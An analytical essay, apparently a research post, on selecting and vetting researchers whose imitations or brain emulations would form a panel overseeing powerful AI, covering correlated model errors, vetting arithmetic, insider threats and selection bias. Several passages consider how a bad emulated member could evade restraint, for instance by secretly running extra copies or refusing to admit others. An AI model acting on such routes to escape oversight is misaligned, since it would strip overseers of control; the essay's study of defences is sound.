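Changing the base model has not helped much by itself. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none distinguished people better than GPT-4.1 did. Using a different base model for each member should help more, since models from different families are less alike than repeated runs of one model. But Kohli's results suggest that the benefit is limited. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was worth only 1.9 independent judges, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

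Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of human answers, has had mixed results. Park and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2% with a smaller model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would face. Ahn and colleagues studied a model trained on answers to different questions. Its answers spread out to 93% of the human range of variation, up from 63%, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as before. A project asking new research questions would also have to train on answers to different questions, because the new ones would have no earlier answers.

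The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful chat assistant may be part of the problem. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites tests on the Psych-201 behavioural dataset in which this training made models match human behaviour less well. A project could build its imitations on a model without this training. Such models don't reliably follow an instruction to play a person, though, so the project would probably have to train them on each researcher's writings.

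*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared simpler ways to vary a model's answers, using seven models and 100 open-ended questions. Assigning the model a job in one sentence produced most of the available gain in variety, and further biographical detail added little. Asking for diverse perspectives or increasing the randomness of the answers did almost nothing. Adding personas helped more than describing each one at greater length. When Yao divided twenty personas into groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% for two random halves of the model's ordinary answers. These figures measure how many different opinions appear, not whether they are sensible or whether a real person would hold them.

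Whether the personas interacted also mattered. When Yao questioned each persona alone over three rounds, giving the model personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82%. When five personas discussed the question together, the increase was only 15%. Recording each imitation's judgment before it sees the others' would therefore be an easy precaution, though it can't create differences that the imitations never had.

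A project can at least test how much individuality has survived. When Ahn and colleagues compared the predictions for each person with somebody else's answers, the model's already small success at predicting deviations almost vanished, which showed that it had learned something about the particular people. A project could have its candidates privately answer new research questions, then check whether each imitation matches its own researcher better than it matches the others. Questions on which the candidates disagree would be the most informative. If one candidate's imitation predicts a second candidate's answers as well as the second's own imitation does, emulating the second candidate adds very little.

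### Why a faithful brain emulation would escape

Two faithful brain uploads would each get their opinions from the wiring of a different researcher's brain, not from a shared base model. Their errors would therefore be only as correlated as the two researchers' own errors.

Unfaithful uploads of twelve different people might still drift in the same direction if they all had the same machine-learned patches or the same slightly wrong rules for learning. Wyeth's plan to train each imitation from an untrained network removes the shared base model, but the networks would still share a design and a training method, and nobody has tested how alike that would make them.

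## Dividing a fixed vetting effort among candidates

Two imitations built on the same base model may be nearly interchangeable, but the project still has to vet both researchers. The best way to divide a fixed amount of vetting among candidates depends mostly on how much harm one bad pick could do acting alone.

### Twelve rounds of vetting

Suppose a project can carry out 12 vetting rounds. As before, 5% of the candidates would be bad picks, and each round rejects half of the bad candidates and a tenth of the good ones. The project can select one person who has passed 12 rounds, three who have passed four each, six who have passed two each, or twelve who have passed one each. The table is based on the assumption that each person's honesty is independent of the others'.

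| Seats | Rounds each | Risk for each member | At least one bad | At least two bad | Half or more bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | – | 0.0045% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50% | 1.5% | 0.0074% | 0.0074% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 0.37% | 0.0079% |
| 12 | 1 | 2.8% | 29% | 4.4% | 0.00004% |

For example, a member who has passed one round has a 97.2% chance of being good. The chance that all twelve are good is 0.972^12, or about 71%, so the chance of at least one bad pick is about 29%.

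These figures make deep vetting look better than it is. They count only the rounds spent on people who get a seat. Most good candidates fail at least one of 12 rounds, so filling the single seat would take about 26 rounds on average, spread over nearly four candidates, while filling twelve seats would take about 14. The figures also assume that the twelfth round is as informative as the first. If rounds after the fourth rule out no more unsuitable candidates, the single person's risk stays at 0.5%, about a hundred times the figure in the table.

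### Why the combining rule reverses the advice

If each member can act alone, one bad pick is enough for disaster, so the project should vet a few people deeply. Each extra seat adds someone who might betray the project and leaves less vetting for everyone. Going from three seats to twelve quadruples the number of people but raises the expected number of bad picks about 23-fold, from 0.015 to 0.34.

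After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards at nuclear plants can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan explains the argument in *How a System Backfires* with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that an aircraft will lose all power, but more likely that some engine will catch fire and destroy the aircraft.

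Ghaffarzadegan then simulated managers who hire more guards whenever security falls short of a target, while their capacity to check on guards stays fixed. Security improves at first, but falls again before reaching the target because more infiltrators get in. The managers then hire even more guards. The simulation uses no real data on infiltration, so it shows only that the argument is consistent. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) provides a little real evidence, citing interviews suggesting that hurried hiring lowered standards at some American nuclear plants.

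If the panel decides by majority, the advice reverses. The chance that half of twelve lightly vetted people are bad is about a hundred times smaller than the chance that one deeply vetted person is bad. Six bad members out of twelve must have passed six rounds of vetting in total, and so must three out of six. The vetting gives the same protection in both cases, but when only one candidate in twenty is bad, picking six bad people is much less likely than picking three. On a panel of one, a bad member must have passed all 12 rounds, so a panel of one still does slightly better than a panel of three or six.

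This advice depends on bad candidates being rare. If 13% of candidates were bad, one deeply vetted person would be about as safe as twelve lightly vetted ones. At 20%, the single person would be about seven times safer. How ties are treated also matters. If a tied vote fails, three bad members out of six can't pass anything by themselves, and the chance of having four is 0.0001%.

Requiring unanimity makes harmful proposals even harder to pass. For one to pass, every member would have to be bad, and together they must have passed all 12 vetting rounds, however the project divides them. Two seats with six rounds each therefore have a risk of 0.0002%, a nineteenth of the risk with one seat. However, any bad member could block a good proposal. This may be tolerable if the proposal is to release a new AI system, since blocking it only causes delay. But if the panel must be unanimous to raise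 an alarm, one bad member can prevent the warning.

People who handle nuclear weapons use a compromise called the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. On a panel, the two-person rule would favour having few members and vetting them deeply, because the chance of picking at least two bad members is 0.0074% with three seats but 4.4% with twelve.

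Even under majority rule, one bad member can do damage without controlling the vote. Suppose that honest members are right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a proposal needs seven of twelve votes to pass. A sound proposal fails 1.9% of the time if everyone is honest, and 5.0% of the time if one member always votes the wrong way. On a panel of three, one such member raises the error rate from 10% to 36%. If a panel of twelve averages numerical estimates, one liar shifts the result by only a twelfth of the amount they misstate, but they can misstate their estimate by any amount. Using the median (the middle estimate) instead prevents most of this distortion.

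But bad members may not cooperate. Two spies from rival governments might expose each other, so bad members are less likely to control the panel than to make up half of it.

### A fault that affects every member

A single cause could also make every panel member a bad pick. Someone could tamper with the copying software, a government could plant a group of candidates who vouch for each other, or great power might corrupt everyone who gets it. Suppose these possibilities add up to a 0.5% chance that all members are bad, whatever the size of the panel.

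| Seats | At least one bad | Half or more bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505% | 0.505% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.507% |
| 6 | 9.7% | 0.508% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.500% |

The risk can't fall below 0.5% at any group size, no matter how well the project vets each person. If members can act alone, it is still better to choose a few people and vet them deeply. Under majority rule, the number of seats now makes almost no difference to security, so the project can choose it for other reasons, such as the range of views.

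The figure of 0.5% is invented, but even a much smaller shared risk would outweigh the differences between panel sizes under majority rule. Halving a 0.5% risk would lower it by 0.25 percentage points, about 30 times the highest majority risk in the first table. The project should therefore spend some of its effort on reducing shared risks. It could have separate teams vet different members, so that one deceived interviewer can't approve the whole panel, and it could build the emulations on different base models. It could also require the consent of living people who have no emulation on the panel.

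### Whether the others would restrain a bad member

Wyeth expected a fairly large group of emulations to handle its bad members as people do now, by banding together and enforcing norms. If each member can act alone, twelve lightly vetted members would have to stop a bad one about 95% of the time to be as safe as three deeply vetted members, even if the three never restrained each other. The twelve have a 29% chance of including a bad pick, compared with 1.5% for the three.

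Bunn offers the best argument for greater numbers. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the fight becomes four against four, but if one of 20 guards does, it becomes 19 against four. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule everywhere it is needed.

The comparison with guards has a weakness, because a guard who changes sides is still only one person. If twelve emulated researchers have equal computing power, a traitor faces opponents with eleven times as much as he has. But a traitor who secretly runs twelve copies outnumbers eleven colleagues who run one each. A commenter made a broader version of this objection to Wyeth, arguing that large differences in power have always led to abuse and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever. People can threaten to overthrow a modern government, but emulations on somebody's private server could not rise up against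 its owner. Wyeth replied that many people would work on the problem before uploading became practical.

That reply gives some reason for hope but doesn't support relying on restraint in the first batch. If nearly everyone had an emulation, power might be spread about as widely as it is now. But the first ten emulations would have enormous advantages over billions of slower people, and nine of them would have to restrain the tenth. So someone outside the panel would need to control each member's computing power, and the members would need to see what the others are running.

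The honest members also have to notice the betrayal and take it seriously. In the Stanford News Service interview *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan said he was struck by how creatively people explain away warning signs. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, an FBI agent learned that Hasan had emailed a jihadi cleric about whether killing fellow soldiers was permissible, but decided that he was doing research. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, warns managers against assuming that well-liked employees are trustworthy. It cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

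A large group may watch less carefully because each member relies on the others. If each of eleven honest members has a 20% chance of noticing a plot, at least one will notice 91% of the time. If relying on colleagues cuts each member's chance to 5%, the group's chance falls to 43%. In Sagan's model, each guard starts with 75% effectiveness and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn shows that this result depends on the assumed loss. If each new colleague instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current value, a larger force soon becomes almost completely effective.

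Nobody had the data to choose between these models, so Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. An emulation project could run similar exercises much more cheaply. It could have one member pretend to betray the others, record how often they stop it, and repeat the exercise with three, six and twelve members. A high success rate would be encouraging, although a member who really planned to betray the others might be more careful than one who was pretending.

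### What the theory of committee size adds

Committee theorists have studied a version of this problem in which members are honest but larger committees may have less competent members. If competence doesn't fall, Condorcet's jury theorem favours the larger committee. *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2005) proves the same for odd-sized committees drawn at random from a pool of unequal experts, provided that each is right more than half the time. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, give criteria and an algorithm for choosing the size when competence falls as the committee grows. For example, one person who is right 80% of the time does as well as a majority of three who are each right 71% of the time, or of five who are each right 67% of the time. If expanding the committee lowers competence below those levels, the single person is better.

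Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, give an exact condition for adding two people to an odd-numbered panel. The newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one only if the panel was one vote short and both newcomers vote correctly. They turn a right decision into a wrong one only if the panel had a majority of one and both vote incorrectly. If each existing member is right with probability p and each newcomer with probability q, adding them helps when

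(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

If the existing members are right 80% of the time, the newcomers have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, however large the panel is. *Are two better than one?* (2017) gives a related condition for members of unequal accuracy whose votes are weighted differently. Two newcomers improve the group if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. The ideal weight for someone who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

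By this standard, light vetting does almost no harm. If a member is right 80% of the time when honest, and has a 2.8% chance of being a bad pick who always votes wrongly, they are right about 78% of the time. Under committee theory, the wider panel is therefore nearly always better. But the theory includes the risk of a bad pick only as a slightly higher error rate, and leaves out the possibility that a bad pick may save a lie for the most important vote.

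*A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018) studies the trade-off between a few excellent representatives and many mediocre ones. In its model, a population splits into groups that each elect one representative, so larger groups mean better representatives but fewer of them. In one example, 2,000 voters' chances of being right are spread evenly between 44% and 55%, and each group elects the member most likely to be right.

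| Group size | Representatives | Average chance that a representative is right | Approximate chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 51.3% | 79% |
| 8 | 250 | 53.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 100 | 54.5% | 79% |

Groups of eight are best. Smaller groups elect representatives who are hardly better than chance, while larger groups elect so few representatives that luck plays a bigger part in the vote.

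Magdon-Ismail and Xia find that if extra representatives cost nothing, the best group size stays below a fixed limit, so the number of representatives should grow in proportion to the population. If costs and benefits both grow as powers of the numbers involved, the best number of representatives grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the population, so it would roughly double from a thousand voters to a million. The second result is closer to the project's situation, because each extra member takes a lot of effort to vet.

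Revel and colleagues reach an even more extreme conclusion for voting when there is no penalty for adding voters. Even assuming that a population can identify its best experts perfectly, they find that the ideal congress contains between about 17% and 50% of the population if competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 candidates, the top five would already be wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so most of the recommended members would be there to remove a tiny error. Angere, Olsson and Genot simulate juries that deliberate before voting, and conclude that going beyond 12 to 15 jurors probably adds a negligible amount.

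The closest theoretical match to dividing up vetting is *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024), which models a group that splits a fixed amount of preparation time among its members. Each member starts with a 50% chance of being right and improves steadily with study. If the total time would bring one person to 80%, three people who share it equally reach only 60% each, and their majority is right 65% of the time. To do better than one person, a group of three must learn at least twice as fast, for instance by teaching each other. A group of seven must learn more than three times as fast, and a group of eleven more than four times.

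The result reverses if study stops helping after some point. If nobody can do better than a two-thirds chance of being right, more study doesn't help one person who has reached that limit, but a majority of three such people can reach 74%. Vetting improves the project's knowledge of the members rather than the members themselves, but it probably has a similar limit, since some liars can fool every interviewer. If rounds after the fourth reveal nothing, one person vetted for 12 rounds has a 0.5% chance of being bad, while three people vetted for four rounds each have only a 0.0074% chance of having a bad majority. The project should then stop vetting someone when further rounds reveal little, and use the remaining effort to fill another seat. But if each member can act alone, the extra seats still triple the risk.

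### Why choosing a panel differs from choosing the best person

Psychologists and neuroscientists study a related choice called the breadth–depth problem. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*, imagine someone with limited time to examine many options, such as a funder choosing a vaccine to develop. The person must decide in advance how long to examine each option, and then choose the one that looks best. When the total time is too short to distinguish the options well, the best plan is to divide it equally among five options and ignore the rest.

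When vetting time is fixed, examining more candidates raises the expected quality of the best one among them but weakens the evidence about each. If the candidates' quality follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of six 1.27. When evidence is scarce, the expected benefit is proportional to this average divided by the square root of the number of candidates. That gives 0.515 for four, 0.520 for five and 0.517 for six, so five is the best number by a very small margin. With more total time, the best number of candidates rises, but more slowly than the time does.

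According to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, it is better to examine a few options closely when most are good, and to sample more widely when most are poor. If 95% of candidates are honest, this would seem to favour vetting a few of them closely.

However, the theory fits a project that will emulate one person much better than one that needs a panel. Someone looking for the best vaccine can forget the runners-up, but a panel keeps several people, and the value of each depends on who else is on it. Vetting for the project is also meant to find people who are trustworthy enough for the power they will have, rather than the most trustworthy people in the field.

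The published version, *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, makes clear that the chooser can't use early results to decide when to stop examining an option, and notes that equal times are best partly because the options look identical beforehand. But candidates for a panel don't look identical, and a project can change its plans as it learns about them.

### Vetting in stages

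If early results can guide later vetting, a project should screen many people lightly and save deep vetting for finalists. Suppose a check of employment records takes one day and rejects 12% of candidates, while a full investigation takes ten days and rejects 30%. Doing the records check first takes an average of 9.8 days per candidate, because only 88% go on to the investigation. Doing the investigation first takes 10.7 days. If the order doesn't affect the results, the same people pass either way, so it makes sense to start with the check that takes the fewest days per rejection.

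Light screening can also compare the candidates' views, since much of the evidence is in their published work. If two people make the same assumptions and use the same methods, the project can drop one before starting months of references and interviews. Honesty is much harder to judge from published work, so those slower checks should come later.

Finalists don't all need the same depth of vetting. A project with 12 rounds of vetting could spend four on each of two researchers, who must both approve any dangerous action, and one on each of four advisers, who can only propose ideas and criticise them. The chance that both approvers are bad is 0.0025%, lower than the risk from one person who has passed all 12 rounds, and the panel has six people's views. There is still an 11% chance that at least one adviser is bad and could persuade honest approvers to do something harmful, so the approvers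 would need to check important claims for themselves.

A project can also start small and admit more members later. Suppose it seats three people after four rounds each, then raises enough money for another 12 rounds and seats three more after four rounds each. The chance of at least one bad pick among the six is 3.0%, compared with 9.2% if it had seated all six at the start after two rounds each. The chance that half or more are bad falls from 0.0079% to about 0.0002%. Before the second group joins, the smaller panel can do useful work, and the project can learn from it which views are missing.

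The project should save some of its later vetting effort for rechecking current panel members. Sagan says that vetting often becomes less reliable when more people need security clearances. A growing panel could have the same problem if the project vets only newcomers.

Gradual admission gives the first members a dangerous advantage because they might refuse to share power. When a commenter asked Wyeth why the first emulations would let others in, he could offer no guarantee, but said he would probably bring in many more people in the second batch rather than rule alone. A project shouldn't have to rely on such intentions. Before running the first emulation, it can set a schedule for admitting others and let people outside the panel control admissions.

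## How selection criteria make a panel alike

The people who choose a panel's members can shape its opinions without asking candidates for theirs. This happens when they select for a quality that is more common, or easier to notice, among people with certain views. The members may still disagree with each other, so the panel can look varied even when its average opinion is far from the field's.

### Choosing for trust and getting a viewpoint

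Suppose a project rates 1,200 candidates for trustworthiness and seats the top twelve. The candidates disagree about whether today's training methods will fail as AI systems become more capable, and the vetters happen to give pessimists higher ratings. Call the rating T and the degree of pessimism V, and scale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is r, then

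V = rT + √(1 − r²) E

where E is the part of a person's pessimism that has nothing to do with the rating. Choosing people by T doesn't affect E, so the average pessimism of the chosen people is r times their average rating. On a bell curve, people above a cut-off t have an average rating of λ = φ(t)/p, where φ(t) is the height of the curve at the cut-off and p is the share of candidates who get in. The panel's average view therefore shifts by

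rλ

and the standard deviation of its views becomes

√(1 − r²λ(λ − t))

If researchers' scores on a selection criterion are normally distributed, the top 1% starts at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean (t) and averages 2.67 above it (λ). If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with researchers' views, selecting the top 1% shifts the average view by 1.6 standard deviations but only reduces the spread of views to 0.82 of what it was.

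| Share chosen | Shift, r = 0.3 | Spread, r = 0.3 | Shift, r = 0.6 | Spread, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.82 |

As selection gets stricter, the panel's average keeps shifting but its spread barely narrows. Even if all twelve members had the same rating, the panel would still have 80% of the field's spread, because E would still vary. About 97% of the people chosen this way come from the pessimistic half of the field, and there is a 74% chance that all twelve do. They would still have plenty to disagree about, since some would be mildly pessimistic and others extremely so.

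Measuring disagreement within the panel would therefore miss the problem. A project could detect it by asking all 1,200 candidates the same few questions and comparing the panel's average answer with the average for all candidates.

The shift does no harm if trustworthy people are more careful thinkers and careful thinking leads to pessimism, because the panel is then closer to the truth than the field is. But if the vetters simply like pessimists and the truth lies at the field's average, the panel's typical error is 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for a single candidate picked at random.

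A rating could have a correlation of 0.6 with pessimism even if none of its criteria concern opinions. A project would probably combine several criteria, and small correlations add up. If four unrelated criteria each have a correlation of 0.3 with pessimism, a rating that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.6.

### Trusting people who reason alike

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, has proposed building AI that stays "corrigible", meaning that it lets the people in charge correct it. His proposal depends on those people being wise and trustworthy, and he has described how he would pick them. He thinks he would have a good chance of finding them if he had a year, plenty of money and access, and no pressure.

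Harms would begin with people he already trusts, ask how they would choose, and look for techniques several of them suggest and names that come up independently. He would get to know people widely considered trustworthy and try to understand how they earned that reputation. He would prefer older people who have come through intense pressure without changing deeply, who can cooperate, and who change their minds in response to a logical argument. They should also have little to gain personally. He would want as much diversity as he could get without lowering the standard, because agreement among different people is more reliable than groupthink.

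The procedure is sensible, and Harms sees the danger of a uniform group, but several of the steps could still produce one. If a candidate rejects an argument's premises, the person making the argument may easily conclude that the candidate doesn't respond to logic. A preference for older candidates also matters in a young field like alignment, because most of them will have formed their habits of thought in another field.

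A shared way of reasoning doesn't offer much protection either, because an infiltrator can learn a group's favourite arguments more easily than an honest outsider can pretend to believe them. Harms doubts that he could reliably choose well if people tried to manipulate or deceive him, and he doesn't trust governments to choose well either. If nobody can find wise enough people, he would stop the research that makes AI more capable.

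### Referrals within a circle

Looking for independent recommendations can make a panel's members more alike. Suppose there are two schools of 50 candidates each, and ten advisers who all belong to the same school. Each adviser names three trustworthy people, and 90% of the names are from the advisers' own school. A candidate from that school is then nine times as likely as one from the other school to get any given adviser's recommendation.

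If the project only considers people whom at least two advisers named, the advantage grows to about 63 times. On average, five people from the advisers' school qualify, and fewer than one in ten such searches would find anyone from outside it. Because the advisers know the same people, their recommendations are not independent, even if they never discussed the candidates. Drawing five advisers from each school would remove the advantage while still requiring two recommendations.

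The range of candidates can narrow long before anyone asks for names. Danielle Li, an economist who studied favouritism in science funding, told the American Economic Association that students may avoid a field that looks like a closed club. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, she adds that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. A school of thought that vetters have ignored for years may therefore have fewer strong candidates when someone finally looks for them.

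### Tests of competence

Wyeth suggested choosing the first people to emulate partly for philosophical competence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that this would greatly over-represent atheists, because philosophical competence is highly correlated with atheism or even causes it. Many people would oppose the plan, since the people chosen would not share their views. Religion probably has little effect on whether someone can check a proof, but it could affect their judgment of what a powerful AI should value or which minds deserve moral concern.

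The evidence supports Dai's claim about philosophers more than the claim about competence. In *Most philosophers are atheists*, the blogger exapologist (2009) discussed a survey that found this, but a commenter pointed out that theists outnumbered atheists among specialists in the philosophy of religion. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) set out two possible explanations. Believers may be drawn to the philosophy of religion, or the people who know the arguments best may find them convincing. A competence test might favour theists if those specialists wrote it and atheists if philosophers in general did, even if both groups sincerely believed they were measuring only competence.

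Among ordinary Americans, reflective thinking is only weakly linked to religious disbelief. Gervais, Najle and Caluori surveyed a representative sample of 1,417 people and found that reflective thinking predicted disbelief with a coefficient of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for growing up with few visible examples of religious commitment. If 0.13 were the simple correlation and 10% of people were atheists, choosing the top 1% of reflective thinkers would raise the share of atheists to about 17%. That is a much smaller effect than Dai has in mind, but the survey doesn't refute him, because reflective thinking is only one part of philosophical competence.

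Dai would rather pause AI than find better people to upload. Dai thinks the problem needs a breakthrough convincing enough for everyone to accept in metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer philosophical questions. A project that couldn't wait for that breakthrough would have to use somebody's current idea of good philosophy.

A test of alignment research would raise the same difficulty. Suppose candidates have to find the main weakness in a plan for training an honest AI. One examiner expects them to say that the plan would fail on a system cleverer than its trainers, and another that nobody has tried it in an experiment. A strong candidate who gave either answer could get full marks from one examiner and a poor mark from the other. Questions with checkable answers, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug, avoid this problem but test only part of what a panel member has to do.

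### People whom a project can copy

A project that imitates people from their writings can only choose people who have written a lot. MirrorMind used at least 30 publications for each scientist, and the researcher who runs a replica of himself had 8 MB of text. This requirement favours academics and prolific bloggers over people who spend their time building systems or whose employers keep their work secret. If 60% of the researchers in one school of thought and 15% in an equally large one have written enough, the first school makes up 80% of the pool before anyone rates the candidates.

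Wyeth's method in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* doesn't need old writings, but the training has to take place in a carefully controlled environment. A theorist could probably work there, but someone who runs a large laboratory couldn't if they do most of their thinking while talking to the people in it.

Brain uploading would also select for a philosophical opinion. Since the scan destroys the brain, most healthy volunteers would presumably believe that the upload will be them, or at least that it matters as much as they do. With any method, people who think the plan is dangerous will tend to refuse, so the panel would lack the people most likely to notice when the plan is going wrong.

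### Favouritism among grant reviewers

Research funding offers the best evidence on how experts treat work like their own. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of active scientists to score grant applications. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

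Reviewers are more likely to have cited good researchers, so simply comparing applicants they had cited with those they had not would confuse favouritism with quality. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To judge the quality of all applications, including rejected ones, she matched them to papers that the applicants published too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted the citations to those papers.

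Each additional permanent member who was related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by a relative 3.1%, for example from 20% to 20.6%. An increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have had the same effect. The reviewers were also better at recognising good work in their own area, where decisions followed quality over 50% more closely on Li's measure. Removing the influence of related reviewers would have eliminated both their favouritism and their knowledge, and lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

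This is a good reason not to leave vetting entirely to outsiders. Someone from a candidate's own school can tell an original thinker from someone who repeats the school's slogans. Li also models a committee advised by a reviewer with a known bias towards related work. The committee does best to follow the advice up to a certain level of bias, beyond which the advice is useless. So a reference from a close ally may still be worth reading, unless that ally praises every member of the school.

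Li measures quality by citations, which come from scientists in the same field, so her measure can't show whether the whole field favours the wrong work. Her study is also about the quality of science rather than honesty. Old colleagues may know a great deal about a candidate's honesty, but they also have more reason than grant reviewers to hide what they know.

### Harsher experts and unusual ideas

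*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work instead of favouring them. Boudreau and colleagues gave each of 142 researchers at a US medical school 15 proposals chosen at random from a set of 150. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, and they scored them from 1 to 10 without talking to each other. Those whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

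Both results may be right. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in a meeting, so they could help people they admired or argue for their own area. The medical school's reviewers had only the text. Vetting is more like the NIH's process, since nobody can check a person's references without knowing who the person is. But if vetters mark an anonymous test of reasoning, candidates from their own school might get harsher marks.

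The most novel proposals scored poorly whoever reviewed them. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's topic pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth. The researchers couldn't randomise novelty, because making a proposal more novel also changes it in other ways, so the most novel proposals may really have been worse. Reviewers may also have misunderstood them by fitting them into ideas they already had. If so, adding more reviewers from the same field would not help.

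Luck also had a large effect on the scores. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation, and differences between reviewers explained 19%. A candidate's rating could therefore depend nearly as much on the vetter as on the candidate.

### How employers handle the same conflict

Employers face a similar problem when some groups of applicants score lower on average on a test that predicts good work. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (2020) calls this the "validity-diversity dilemma". The research concerns demographic groups, mainly Black and White applicants in the United States, not viewpoints. But the arithmetic is much the same, because in both cases a useful score correlates with something the person choosing doesn't want to select for.

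*Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) proposes changing how much each test counts. For any level of average job performance, some set of weights gives the highest rate of minority hiring. That set is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other weights can improve either result without worsening the other. The method finds the whole range of such sets, and the employer then chooses among them.

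Their example combines a cognitive test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness test and a questionnaire about the applicant's past. A quarter of the applicants are Black, and the employer hires 15% of all applicants.

| Choice of weights | Average performance of people hired | Black hiring rate as a share of the White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest performance | 0.78 | 30% |
| 5% lower performance | 0.74 | 48% |
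| 15% lower performance | 0.66 | 65% |
| Hiring rates within the 80% rule | 0.47 | 80% |
| Conscientiousness test only | 0.35 | 87% |

Giving up 5% of performance raises minority hiring by 51%, mostly by cutting the weight of the cognitive test from 0.28 to 0.09. Later improvements require giving up far more performance. Badly chosen weights can also lower performance for no gain, since the worst ones that reach a ratio of 48% give an average performance of only 0.52.

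A panel project could do something similar. Suppose it has two unrelated checks that predict trustworthiness equally well. One is an interview whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with pessimism, and the other is a study of how candidates have treated their collaborators, which has no correlation with pessimism. Weighting both equally predicts trustworthiness 41% better than the interview alone and reduces the shift toward pessimism among the top 1% of candidates from 1.6 standard deviations to 1.1. Giving the study twice the interview's weight reduces the shift to 0.7 and lowers accuracy by only 5% compared with equal weights.

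The numbers are hard to get because a project has no record of emulated researchers who turned out to be honest or dishonest, whereas an employer can follow thousands of workers to learn how well each test predicts performance. Even in hiring, weights that suit one sample lose some of their benefit in the next, the effect *Diversity Shrinkage* is named after. A newer version of the method by De Corte, Sackett and Lievens kept an advantage in new samples, but the test was small. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett found that simple fixed weights may do just as well even with 500 applicants. With a few dozen candidates, a project should probably give extra weight to whichever checks seem least related to opinions rather than try to calculate precise weights.

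### Using several independent selectors

Separate selection teams help only if they lean in different directions. If one team favours pessimists as strongly as another favours optimists, averaging their ratings cancels out both preferences, and the panel has the same average and spread of views as the field. Letting each team fill half the seats also balances the average, but it produces two camps whose average views are 3.2 standard deviations apart, which would make the panel more divided than the field.

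Averaging the ratings of like-minded teams can make the shift larger, because it cancels the teams' individual mistakes and leaves the preference they share. In an extreme case, three teams' ratings each have a correlation of 0.6 with pessimism and nothing else in common. The average of their ratings has a correlation of 0.79 with pessimism, and the shift in the top 1% grows from 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations.

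The teams should also record their ratings before they see each other's. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored research projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. An unconventional candidate probably gets at least one low rating, and open discussion would then lower the others.

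Apart from the extra work, the main drawback is weaker security. If each team fills its own seats, a foreign government that controls one of two teams could choose half of the panel. Averaging the teams' ratings limits what one corrupt team can do, and so does requiring candidates to meet a minimum standard with both teams. But that requirement would also exclude people whom either team strongly dislikes, so it would tend to produce a panel of moderates.

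### Reserving places for schools

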